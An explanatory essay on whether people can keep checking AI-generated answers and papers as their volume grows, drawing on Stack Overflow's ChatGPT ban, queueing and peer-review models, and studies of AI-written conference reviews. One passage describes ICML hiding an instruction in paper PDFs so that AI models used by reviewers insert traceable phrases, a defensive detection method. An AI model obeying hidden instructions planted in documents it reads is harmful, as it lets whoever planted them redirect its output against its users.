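# Whether people can keep checking AI-generated answers as their number grows

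## How human checking is meant to work, and why it may fail

In human review of AI-generated answers, people read, vote on, accept or approve what an AI system has written so that others can rely on it. This works only while the reviewers can keep up. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had posted thousands of answers written by the chatbot. On 5 December the site's volunteer moderators banned these answers, saying they could not keep up.

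Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 question-and-answer sites in the network run by Stack Exchange, Inc. Readers vote answers up or down, and the best-rated ones rise to the top of the page. The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted, which puts a coloured tick beside it. According to the help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, an accepted answer earns its author 15 points of "reputation" and the asker 2. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the network's volunteers, describes how users who earn more points can flag and edit posts, and later close or delete them by consensus. Each community also elects a few moderators, who are unpaid like the other volunteers and can act alone on complicated cases.

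Human checking is meant to divide the reading among many people, who leave marks such as votes or ticks so that the next visitor doesn't have to start again. Such a mark is a quality signal, which others take as evidence that an answer is good. Its value depends on how the person checked the answer before clicking. Verification means finding out whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it looks good. Unless someone can test the answer, verification requires a careful read, which is one thorough enough that a competent person could notice a real error.

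Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes part of the moderators' complaint, that ChatGPT gave correct answers too rarely and its answers therefore did substantial harm to the site. Programmers had posted wrong answers there for years, and other users had voted them down, but ChatGPT's were harder to deal with. According to the central paragraph of the moderators' announcement, which Willison (2022) reproduced, ChatGPT's answers typically looked as if they might be good and took almost no work to produce, and many of the people posting them had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them first. Recognizing a bad answer often required a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, and thousands of these answers had "effectively swamped" the volunteers.

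Under the ban, moderators would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the posts were otherwise acceptable. They called the ban temporary, but it was still in force when DevClass covered the network's later experiments in *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Eighteen of the network's communities had announced bans by April 2023. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) found that these bans had mixed effects on how many questions people asked and how soon they got an acceptable answer. Under such a ban, a moderator only has to decide whether a machine wrote an answer, not whether the answer is right. This is quicker when the signs are obvious, but otherwise the moderator has to guess whether the person broke the rule.

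On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop using GPT detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and to stop suspending users for AI-generated content in general. Stack Exchange (2023) later published the instruction with its reasons. The detectors had wrongly attributed 32 per cent of posts that predated ChatGPT to a machine, give or take 6 points, and requiring several detectors to agree still left an error rate of about 12 per cent. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their share of activity would predict, although one commenter replied that people there may simply have used ChatGPT more. Moderators could now accept only an author's own free admission as evidence. They denied having relied on detectors as the company claimed, and on 5 June they and many other users went on strike, leaving spam and review queues to pile up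 until the two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Wu and colleagues attribute the anger to years of unilateral decisions by the company, with AI as the trigger. The company had still allowed moderators to suspend anyone who posted many poor answers, provided they gave poor quality as the reason. Judging by its own figures, it was right to distrust the detectors. But judging quality takes the careful reading that the volunteers had said in December they could not supply, and a post on the sister site Server Fault, *Stack Overflow Inc. has decided that ChatGPT answers are allowed*, predicted that little such moderation would happen there because the volunteers did so little moderation of any kind.

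The ChatGPT of 2022 was far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its error rate is out of date. Stack Overflow has also lost nearly all its new questions, which fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Many programmers now ask an AI system instead, where no other users vote on the answer. But a model still writes in seconds what a person needs minutes or hours to check, and in the communities that remain, volunteers still do the checking. Gilbert (2026), a researcher and moderator of a history forum on Reddit, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that keeping a community human has become an additional and gruelling job. If better models make errors rare enough and the stakes are low enough, it is sensible to accept answers without checking them. Where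 an error could do serious harm, though, someone must still look for it, and checking an answer takes just as long when errors are rare.

### The argument in steps

The moderators were describing one site in one week, but Jiaqi Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes much the same complaint about scientific papers. The reasoning applies wherever people vouch for text that a machine can produce. It has five steps, and each needs its own evidence because any of them could be false in a particular place.

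1. Writing an answer became cheap. Few people dispute this. The direct evidence is the cost of an answer, in money or in minutes of its author's time. Posting patterns help too, since someone who posts a dozen long answers in an hour did not write them in the old way. The claim would fail for questions where explaining the problem to a model, and correcting what comes back, takes as long as writing the answer oneself.

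2. Careful reading did not become cheap, or did so much more slowly. A fair test would time competent readers on the same set of answers, with and without AI tools, and count the errors that they find. If the readers with tools found as many errors in a tenth of the time, the claim would be false for answers of that type. Some evidence on cost comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, who used seven AI models to produce 5,880 false or misleading news articles. Writing them cost between 3 and 169 times less than checking them. The checker was an AI agent with web search, so nobody has learnt from this how long a person would take, and an article designed to mislead is probably harder to check than an honest answer about a programming error. The range is also too wide to support any single ratio. Still, the gap was there even with a machine doing the checking.

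3. A good appearance no longer shows that the author made an effort. A plausible scientific paper used to require expertise, labour and time, and in Jiaqi Ma's account this cost acted as a rough filter before any reviewer saw the paper. A long, orderly answer on Stack Overflow worked in a similar way. To test the claim, experts could grade answers from before and after 2022, and a researcher could then measure how well length, fluency and tidy formatting predict the grades. The prediction should have become worse. It might not have: if models are accurate enough, polished answers will again be mostly right. Polish would then be a sign of the tool and no longer of the author's care, and it would not help anyone to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, because both have it.

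4. Many people vote or accept without reading carefully. A vote cast in this way is an inattentive vote. The ban offers no evidence on the point, since the moderators complained of people who posted without checking, and posters are not voters. Nor does the claim depend on AI. If it is true now, it was probably true in 2014, when the site was at its busiest. Records of how long voters had an answer open before they voted would bear on it, and so would seeded errors, which are known errors that a researcher places among ordinary items. If a fluent answer with a serious planted error soon lost votes, the claim would be wrong for that group of voters.

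5. The quality signal therefore weakens as the number of answers grows. The most direct test is to have experts grade random samples of highly voted answers from quiet and busy periods. If the highly voted answers are right equally often in both, the signal has held, whatever happened to the reading.

Part of this last step is arithmetic. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, treats checking as a fixed human capacity V that has to cover G items, each of which uses up an amount κ of it. Machines can do a share m of the checking. Once people can no longer keep up, the share of the checking that gets done is

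m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest. The share of items checked is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the number of items doubles while the number of people stays the same, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. Volume stops mattering only if machines can do all the checking. According to the paper, this result concerns only capacity and does not imply that AI-generated work is less reliable than other work.

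Votes become less reliable only if they keep arriving without careful reading, and the formula doesn't imply that they will. An answer that nobody has read may have no votes, and visitors can see that. Review capacity is the number of careful reads that the available people can do in a given time. Suppose a site's members have a capacity of 1,000 careful reads a week and vote after each one. With 500 new answers a week, each answer gets two careful votes on average. If each also attracts two inattentive votes from people who like the look of it, half of all votes rest on a careful read. If the number of answers rises to 5,000 a week and each still attracts two inattentive votes, only one vote in eleven does. But if the inattentive voters can also cast only a fixed number of votes, the proportion stays at one half and most answers get no votes. The site then has too little review, but the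 votes it shows mean as much as before. Which of the two happens depends on how inattentive voters behave as volume rises, and this is the least certain part of the argument.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will slow down once they notice that checking has fallen behind. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because experts are scarce and mistakes take time to show. The wider this gap, the more a firm gives up by waiting for a human check, and the stronger its incentive to use the output unverified. The model is theoretical, and it leaves open how much firms would pay to avoid a costly mistake. It does fit what the moderators saw, where the people posting saved time and volunteers were left with the checking.

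### Four kinds of check

"A human checked it" can mean at least four things: a passer-by voted on the answer, the person who asked accepted it, an expert reviewed it, or someone approved an action before it happened. The checker has different information in each case, and evidence that one kind of check works is poor evidence that the others do.

Users who come across an answer and vote on it usually don't have the problem themselves. The code that failed is on another person's machine, and voters seldom have a reason to recreate it to test the answer. Stack Overflow tries to compensate by requiring some reputation before a user may vote. When the company proposed dropping the requirement, the volunteers Wu and colleagues interviewed saw an attack on quality control. The requirement does keep out newcomers and spammers, but it tests only the voter's record, and an experienced programmer can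 vote on an answer without reading it as easily as anyone else.

The asker is much better placed than a voter to check an answer. Someone whose program crashes can paste in the proposed fix, run the program and see whether it still crashes, which voters rarely do. This takes little expertise and can expose an error that an expert reading the same lines would miss. But Stack Overflow explains that acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, who may never return to move the tick when a better answer arrives. A fix can also stop the crash and open a security hole. For many other questions, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable or which of two database designs will still be fast in three years, the asker has no quick test and must judge by appearance, much like the voter. Later readers see the same tick whether the asker tested the answer or not. According to Stack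 Exchange, the accepted answer also goes to the top of the page on most sites in the network, though not on Stack Overflow.

Expert review is the detailed read that the moderators had in mind. A person who knows the subject checks the answer for mistakes and has the authority to reject it. Jiaqi Ma explains why this work is slow for scientific papers. A reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract and a figure, but to find out whether its claims hold, the reviewer has to follow the reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions, some of which the author never wrote down. Every reviewer has to do this again from the beginning. An expert's signature doesn't guarantee that the expert did this work. To judge how well reviewers perform, one would need to know their catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous items they identify as such, and their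 false alarms, which are the correct items they mark as wrong.

With approval, nothing happens until a person says yes. Stack Exchange tried this for text on three of its smaller sites. An AI system drafted answers, and each draft stayed hidden until users with at least 50 points of reputation had approved it, as DevClass reported. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands or sending messages, may ask for permission in the same way before they delete a file or make a payment. Unlike the other checks, approval comes before the output takes effect. This matters because a deleted file may be gone, whereas a bad answer on a public page can still be criticized and perhaps corrected years later. But the approver has no result to test, as the person who asked a question does, and sees only a description of what the system proposes. Requests also come in a queue, and work often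 stops until someone answers. Approval can fail through overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It can also fail through approval fatigue, a decline in attention that can affect even experts when they have to approve many items in a row.

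## Estimating how much of the output people can read

Reviewers' time limits how many answers they can check. Their daily capacity is the number of reviewers times the minutes each gives per day, divided by the minutes a careful read takes. If 200 volunteers each give 30 minutes a day and a careful read takes 8 minutes, they have 6,000 minutes, enough for 750 answers a day. They can keep up with 500 new answers a day, but 1,500 would take twice the time they have. Then the backlog grows by 750 answers a day, half the answers go unread, or each answer gets 4 minutes instead of 8.

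A backlog is the easiest of these to notice. After 30 days, 22,500 answers are waiting, and because the volunteers clear 750 a day, a new answer waits 30 days for review. But a public site usually shows answers immediately, so nobody sees a queue. Shorter reads are even harder to notice because every answer still gets a reviewer.

Whether it is better to read half the answers properly or all of them quickly depends on how soon a reviewer starts finding errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error takes k minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/k). With k at 5 minutes, an 8-minute read finds 80 per cent of errors and a 4-minute read finds 55 per cent. Reading everything quickly is then better, because reading half properly finds only 40 per cent of all errors. But if a reviewer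 needs the first 3 minutes just to understand the question, a 4-minute read finds 18 per cent of errors and an 8-minute read finds 63 per cent. Reading half properly is then better, because it finds about 32 per cent of all errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research in which hurrying made patent review worse. Examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

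The 8-minute reading time is the least reliable number in the calculation. Experts who graded AI models' work for *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, needed an estimated 109 minutes per item on average. At that pace, the 200 volunteers could check 55 items a day. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up from OpenAI's GPT-5 on these tasks to 3.6 times, even if every draft were perfect. The length of a text isn't enough to work out the reading time, which according to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the reader knows and what is at stake. Anyone who needs the figure can get it by timing competent people on a sample of their own material.

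The number of reviewers also needs to be estimated carefully. If only 10 of the 200 volunteers know cryptography, the site can check 37 cryptography answers a day, however many people it has for other subjects. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, make this point about companies, where a few senior reviewers or specialists often limit how much can be checked.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

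With 700 new answers a day the volunteers still have time to spare on average, but answers don't arrive evenly. In a quiet hour nobody can read answers that don't exist yet, so the spare time is lost. Answers left over from a busy hour have to wait for the next quiet one, and the closer arrivals come to capacity, the fewer quiet hours there are. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory:

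average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + s²)/2 × average time per item

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and s² measures how much the time per item varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). For example, a single moderator might handle all the cryptography answers and spend an average of 8 minutes on each, with an s² of 1.

| Share of the moderator's capacity in use | Average wait, in working time |
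|---|---|
| 67% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 72 minutes |
| 95% | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 13 hours |

At 100 per cent of capacity, the wait grows without limit. Waits are much shorter in a large pool. If the 200 volunteers spread their work evenly over the day and any of them can take any answer, they finish one about every two minutes, and the average wait at 90 per cent of capacity is about 17 minutes. Long waits therefore appear first in the specialist queues, while the site as a whole still seems to have spare capacity.

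AI can lengthen a queue of work even when it reduces the average time per task. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with an AI draft. But in 15 per cent of cases, the reviewer misses an error that later needs a long repair, which delays everything behind it in the queue. The AI-assisted queue is slower when the manual work would fill less than about 76 per cent of capacity. Above that level, the time saved outweighs the delays from repairs.

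Congestion also gives reviewers a reason to read less. In the same model, a reviewer glances at each draft for warning signs and checks it only if the risk of an error seems high enough to justify delaying everyone else's work. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, the best risk threshold for checking rose from 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful drafts through when there were more of them, but not because they were lazy or careless. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the change applies to real queues.

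### How many errors get through

Capacity determines how many answers people read, but users care about the errors that remain. With V answers, an error rate e, a share c that people read and a catch rate h, the number of undetected errors is

V × e × (1 − c × h).

This assumes that reviewers choose what to read at random and remove every error they catch. The comparison below of two very different sites also assumes that they never remove a correct answer.

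| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (V) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 20% | 2% |
| Share read (c) | 100% | 10% |
| Catch rate (h) | 60% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 120 |
| Errors remaining | 80 | 1,880 |
| Errors among the answers kept | about 9% | about 1.9% |

The large site has more than twenty times as many undetected errors, but a randomly chosen answer there is only a little over a fifth as likely to be wrong. Reviewers catch 120 errors at each site. Naito observes that institutions respond to the errors they catch, because they cannot see the others. A manager who watched only the number of caught errors as the small site grew into the large one would think nothing had changed.

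Reviewers at the large site also read ten times as many answers to catch those 120 errors, so false alarms lead them to discard more good answers. If reviewers at both sites wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct answers they read, the small site loses 40 good answers and the large site loses 490, or about four for every error it catches.

The error rate matters to a person who looks up one answer. It also matters for a site whose collection grows while its number of visits stays the same, because the number of visitors who get a wrong answer is roughly the number of visits times the error rate. The total number of errors matters when every output takes effect whether or not anyone looks it up, as with an agent's actions, code added to a shared program, or references that enter the scientific literature. Naito argues that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, what people can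 tolerate depends on the absolute number of failures, which rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. But the large site also supplies 98,000 correct answers, compared with 800 from the small one. If those answers are useful and the errors are easy to correct, the larger total of errors may be worth accepting.

Lijo works out when checking is worth the time. The break-even error rate is k/(D − R), where k is again the average time to find an error, D is the time lost if the error gets through, and R is the time to repair it during review. With k at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and D at 600 minutes, the break-even rate is 0.85 per cent, and checking takes more time than it saves if the error rate is lower than that. At higher error rates, the best reading time is k multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the break-even rate. This gives about 16 minutes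 per answer at an error rate of 20 per cent and about 4 minutes at 2 per cent, so a tenfold drop in the error rate cuts the reading per answer by nearly three quarters. If the number of answers rises a hundredfold at the same time, the total reading still increases about 27 times.

Nobody knows the error rate without checking. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.85 per cent, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Overestimating a model's reliability can also lose more time than underestimating it. With the same k, a reviewer who believes a model is ten times more reliable than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later damage, whereas one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses 7.

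### Three models of checking under pressure

The formula for undetected errors treats volume, error rate and the share read as independent, but in practice they affect one another. Authors respond to how much reviewers check, and reviewers respond to what they are asked to read. Three formal models from 2026 are meant to represent these effects, two for scientific peer review and one for the economy as a whole.

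You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from "verification pressure". This is the number of claims that arrive in a period, times the cost of checking one, divided by the checking capacity available. The site with 1,500 answers a day and room for 750 has a pressure of 2. Above 1, the share of claims that reviewers check is one divided by the pressure, in this case a half. A checked paper gets a score that reflects its true value. For an unchecked one, reviewers go by appearances, which adds a random error to the score. The correlation between score and true value is then

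1/√(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where q is the share checked and r is the variance of the error from appearances divided by the variance of true value. With half the papers checked and an r of 5, the correlation is 0.67. With a tenth checked and an r of 100 it is 0.11. These values of r are illustrations and not estimates.

Authors in this model divide their effort between real work and polish. Polish pays only when nobody checks, so its return is (1 − q) × γ, where γ stands for how well polish works on a reviewer who goes by appearances. Real work brings diminishing returns, and authors stop doing any of it when

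(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0),

where f′(0) is the return on the very first bit of real work. Set that return at 1 and γ at 1.5. At a pressure of 2 the return on polish is 0.75, and authors still do some real work. At a pressure of 4, reached with 3,000 answers a day, it is 1.125 and they do none. A journal's reputation doesn't enter into the condition, so a prestigious journal can cross the line while the papers it published earlier still look sound.

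You et al. call this collapse mathematically inevitable if claims and the ease of polishing them grow exponentially while checking capacity stays the same. But volume alone cannot cause it. Since 1 − q is never more than 1, authors keep doing some real work under any pressure as long as γ is below f′(0). The model also doesn't penalize authors whose polished but empty work fails a check; they just gain nothing from the polish. A serious penalty would make empty work less attractive even if checks were rare, and You et al. do recommend random audits. They say it would count against their theory if a field's scores stayed close to the truth for a long time despite high pressure and noisy signals.

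Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion even when the number of researchers submitting work does not grow. In the paper, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope (how ambitious and extensive it is). The editor decides in advance how thorough a review each level of scope will get. Reviewers volunteer more hours when each hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge on average.

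Scope helps the editor only while it is expensive to fake. A weak researcher will stay away from the review meant for strong work as long as

gain from being treated as strong ≤ extra cost of producing a paper of that scope.

AI pushes the right-hand side towards zero. The editor can respond by demanding more scope from strong researchers, but the reviewers then have more to read. Or the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny and weak ones more. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge than it could. Reviewers then spend fewer hours reviewing, which reduces the amount of verified knowledge further. Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, making papers easier to produce can no longer increase either the reviewers' hours or the knowledge they verify, and may reduce both, even if the editor always makes the best possible decision.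 The decline can level off once the editor treats all papers alike.

If the editor could see quality directly, the same technical progress would never reduce either quantity. The damage in this model therefore comes from step 3 of the argument, where a paper's appearance stops showing how much effort went into it, and adding reviewers would not fix that. The model also implies that a reliable hint of quality that is easy to get becomes more valuable as writing takes less effort. Society may still gain, because producing research takes fewer resources.

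The claim about reviewers withdrawing is less well supported. Achim assumes that an hour of reviewing is as burdensome with AI as without it, and cites data from a large submission system where reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 but only 22 per cent in 2024. But invitations more than doubled over those years, so the number of acceptances stayed about level or rose slightly. The supply of reviewing seems to have fallen behind demand but not yet to be shrinking. Much of the period was also before ChatGPT.

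Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply the idea to all work in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, firms automate a task when a machine does it for less than the human wage. They can afford to verify the result when

wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the verifier's experience

is below what the firm is willing to spend on verification. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the choice was right. With enough computing power, machines in the model take over every task. If people can afford to verify 30 per cent of tasks, the other 70 per cent of the machines' work eventually goes out unverified. How much harm this does depends on how far the machines have drifted from what people want. With no drift, unverified work would do no harm in the model.

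The model counts the time spent waiting for the truth as part of verification, because the verifier is liable in the meantime. This total differs from the 8 minutes of a careful read and is often much larger. But an expert doesn't always have to wait. A lawyer, for example, may see at once that a contract clause is unenforceable, without waiting for a lawsuit. The model allows for this by dividing by experience, so its predictions for a profession depend heavily on how often experts can foresee the outcome.

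### Whether human capacity is fixed

The three models treat human capacity differently. You et al. hold it fixed and list this as a limitation of their model, but their main proposal is to use AI to raise it. Achim lets reviewers choose their hours, and Catalini, Hui and Wu let experience grow or decay. Since capacity can change, the main question is whether it can grow as fast as the volume of output.

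Hiring and training more reviewers helps only for a limited time if the volume of answers keeps compounding. Suppose the site with 500 answers a day grows by 30 per cent a year. It passes its capacity of 750 after about a year and a half. If it doubles its volunteers to 400, it passes the new limit of 1,500 a little more than four years from the start. Under Naito's assumptions, doubling capacity at this growth rate always delays overload by 2.6 years, and even permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent delays it by only 11.4 years. Capacity has to grow by the same percentage as volume every year to keep up permanently. However, Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and volume may not compound for long. At Stack Overflow, for example, new questions have almost stopped. A forecast of overload therefore needs evidence that volume will keep growing in the particular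 setting.

Paying reviewers can cover a moderate shortfall. In *GDPval*, reviewing costs $86 for 109 minutes, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, reading the 750 answers that volunteers cannot get to on a day with 1,500 would take 100 hours and cost about $4,700. On a day with 100,000 answers, reading the remainder would cost about $630,000. A company might pay the first sum, but hardly anyone would pay the second for programming answers. Achim finds that if researchers paid for the reviewing time they used, cheaper production would increase the total benefit after costs. However, paying by the hour or by the report does not reward care or thoroughness.

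Better tools could do more, because they can reduce the time per answer for every reviewer at once. But they have to reduce the total time, including the time people spend checking the tool's work and repairing what it misses. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a condition for rescuing an overloaded queue, which can be applied to the volunteers with 1,500 answers a day, who have just 4 minutes for each. If a tool cuts the total time per answer from 8 minutes to 3, the backlog stops growing once they use it for more than 80 per cent of answers. If it cuts the total only to 5 minutes, the backlog keeps growing even if they use it for every answer. In Achim's model, a tool that saves reviewing time also leads reviewers to offer at least as many hours as before, because each hour achieves more. However, *Managing Verification Debt* warns that more capable models also produce more interconnected material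 and take people into fields they know less well, where checking is slower.

People can also catch more errors in the same hours by choosing better which answers to read. Reviewers at the large site read 10,000 randomly chosen answers and caught 120 errors. If a quick, crude screen could pick out 10,000 answers with an error rate of 8 per cent instead of 2, the same reading would catch 480. Lei You (2026) calculates in *Epistemic Throughput* that the extra benefit from screening grows at best with the square root of the number of items screened, so screening four times as many can at most double it. When people can check only a tiny fraction of the items, a large benefit also requires a screen that scores a few items far above all the others. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number screened. The analysis does not account for opponents, who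 can write answers that pass the screen if they know what it detects.

The capacity to check answers can also shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people gain experience by doing the work and lose it without practice. If machines take over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, fewer experts will be able to check the machines later, unless someone pays for practice done only as training. In Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini says that "the ladder is breaking", and the article reports a fall of around 16 per cent in the employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure does not measure anyone's ability to check answers. If the argument is right, the shortage will appear only when today's senior reviewers retire, and training their replacements will take years.

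## Recognising a review system that is overloaded

Most organizations don't measure their review capacity, so they usually discover an overload by its effects. Submissions grow faster than the supply of reviewers, reviewers have AI write their reports, errors that a short check would have caught get through, or reviewers refuse new work. All of these happened in 2025 and 2026, most visibly in scientific peer review, though overload is not the only possible cause.

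### More papers by the same deadline

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where volunteers review the submissions by a fixed date. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) reports that its main track received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, collects the counts for earlier years.

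| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 21.9% |
| 2023 | 6,538 | 1,827 | 27.9% |
| 2024 | 9,473 | 2,610 | 27.5% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Sources differ slightly on these counts. For 2024, Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* lists 9,653 submissions, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), gives 23,918 for 2026. The 2025 count excludes papers that ICML rejected without review, which the 2026 count may include. By any of these counts, submissions roughly doubled in a year.

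Overload at a conference with a deadline doesn't show up as a visible queue. ICML accepted almost the same share of papers in 2026 as in 2025, but giving each submission the same attention required about twice as many reviewer hours. Su and Su, the conference's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. ICML also has "reciprocal reviewers", who review while their own papers are under review. This lets the number of reviewers rise with the number of papers, but people submitting for the first time are not yet experienced reviewers.

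Journals have no common deadline, so an overload there should lead to longer waits and more refused invitations to review. According to Achim, submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30 per cent to 3.1 million. Patent offices may face the same pressure. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month is too short to establish a trend, and a rise in submissions means overload only if the time available for reviewing fails to keep up. Reviewers are accepting a smaller share of invitations, which is better evidence that it is failing to keep up.

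### Reviews written by machines

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran them through a detector made and sold by Pangram, which also published the analysis. The detector sorts texts into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference, or 21 per cent, in the last class, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

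Researchers without a stake in Pangram have since tested it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models polish them or write new ones for the same papers. Pangram recognized 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. But it also labelled as AI-generated 3.1 per cent of the human reviews that had only been polished, a use of AI that ICLR allowed. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21 per cent may be too high.

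Even if a model had polished all the remaining reviews at ICLR, these error rates would lower the estimate only from 21 to about 19 per cent, so polishing alone cannot explain much of it. A bigger doubt is that the detector may count a review as fully AI-generated when the reviewer read the paper, noted their main points and asked a model to write them out. The estimate is therefore fairly good for how many reviews a model worded, but it cannot reliably be used to judge how many papers went unread.

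*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught reviewers who broke its rules on AI use, without using a detector. The organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, where a human reader would not see it, telling any AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI at all. A person checked every case, and the organizers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

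That 1 per cent is a minimum, because reviewers could have known about the trap for almost the whole review period, some models ignored the instruction, and anyone who rewrote the model's text could avoid detection. The count also covers only reviewers who had promised to avoid AI, while others were allowed to use it to understand papers and polish reviews. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate for ICLR.

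Machine-written reviews also make haste harder to spot, because a rushed review is no longer necessarily short. Emi found that reviews with more AI text were longer, though much of the extra text was filler, and gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers had delegated the judgement as well as the wording. That is plausible, but lenient reviewers may also be more inclined to use AI, and comparing averages cannot separate the two explanations.

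### Errors that got past reviewers

Anyone can expose an invented reference in minutes by searching for its title. Yet Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and USENIX Security had at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. The reviewers may have read the argument carefully and skipped the bibliography, so the estimate is evidence only that nobody looked up those references. Invented references will also become less useful as a warning sign. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's references were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent any, so a clean bibliography will be little evidence that anyone checked the paper.

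Proofs take a long time to check. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes a paper that ICML 2026 honoured as a "spotlight" although one reviewer had admitted not checking all the proofs carefully. AI agents later found a wrong term in one of the proofs.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a contest that invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, about a third of the accepted papers. At least one claim held up in 51 per cent of the papers examined, and 266 papers held up completely. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

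For these figures, participants published a logbook of their tests for each paper, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each claim. Participants chose their own papers, so the sample isn't random. They also made about three attempts per paper, which gave each paper several chances to fail. Suppose an agent wrongly falsifies 2 per cent of the sound claims it tests. If each paper gets three attempts, each attempt tests five claims, and mistakes are independent, 26 per cent of flawless papers would end up with at least one falsified claim.

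The rules published by Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a small-scale reproduction, and none otherwise. So participants had no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper, but they had a reason to avoid an inconclusive result.

The verdicts often conflicted. A commenter replying to ProCreations, the participant in second place on the leaderboard, recounted the data and found 405 claims, spread over 240 papers, that had been both verified and falsified. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, other participants' agents had verified 142. A conflict doesn't mean that the falsification was wrong. For one mathematical claim, ProCreations tested the extreme value that the paper explicitly included and found that the claim failed there. The other participant tested mostly easier values and attributed a failure close to the extreme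 to slow convergence. GLM-5.2, the AI model that judged every logbook, accepted both because each logbook supported its own conclusion.

Abid reports that reviewers of the results disproved some of the falsifications, while several authors confirmed errors and began correcting their papers. Real errors had therefore passed peer review, but 23 per cent is not an estimate of the share of papers that contain errors.

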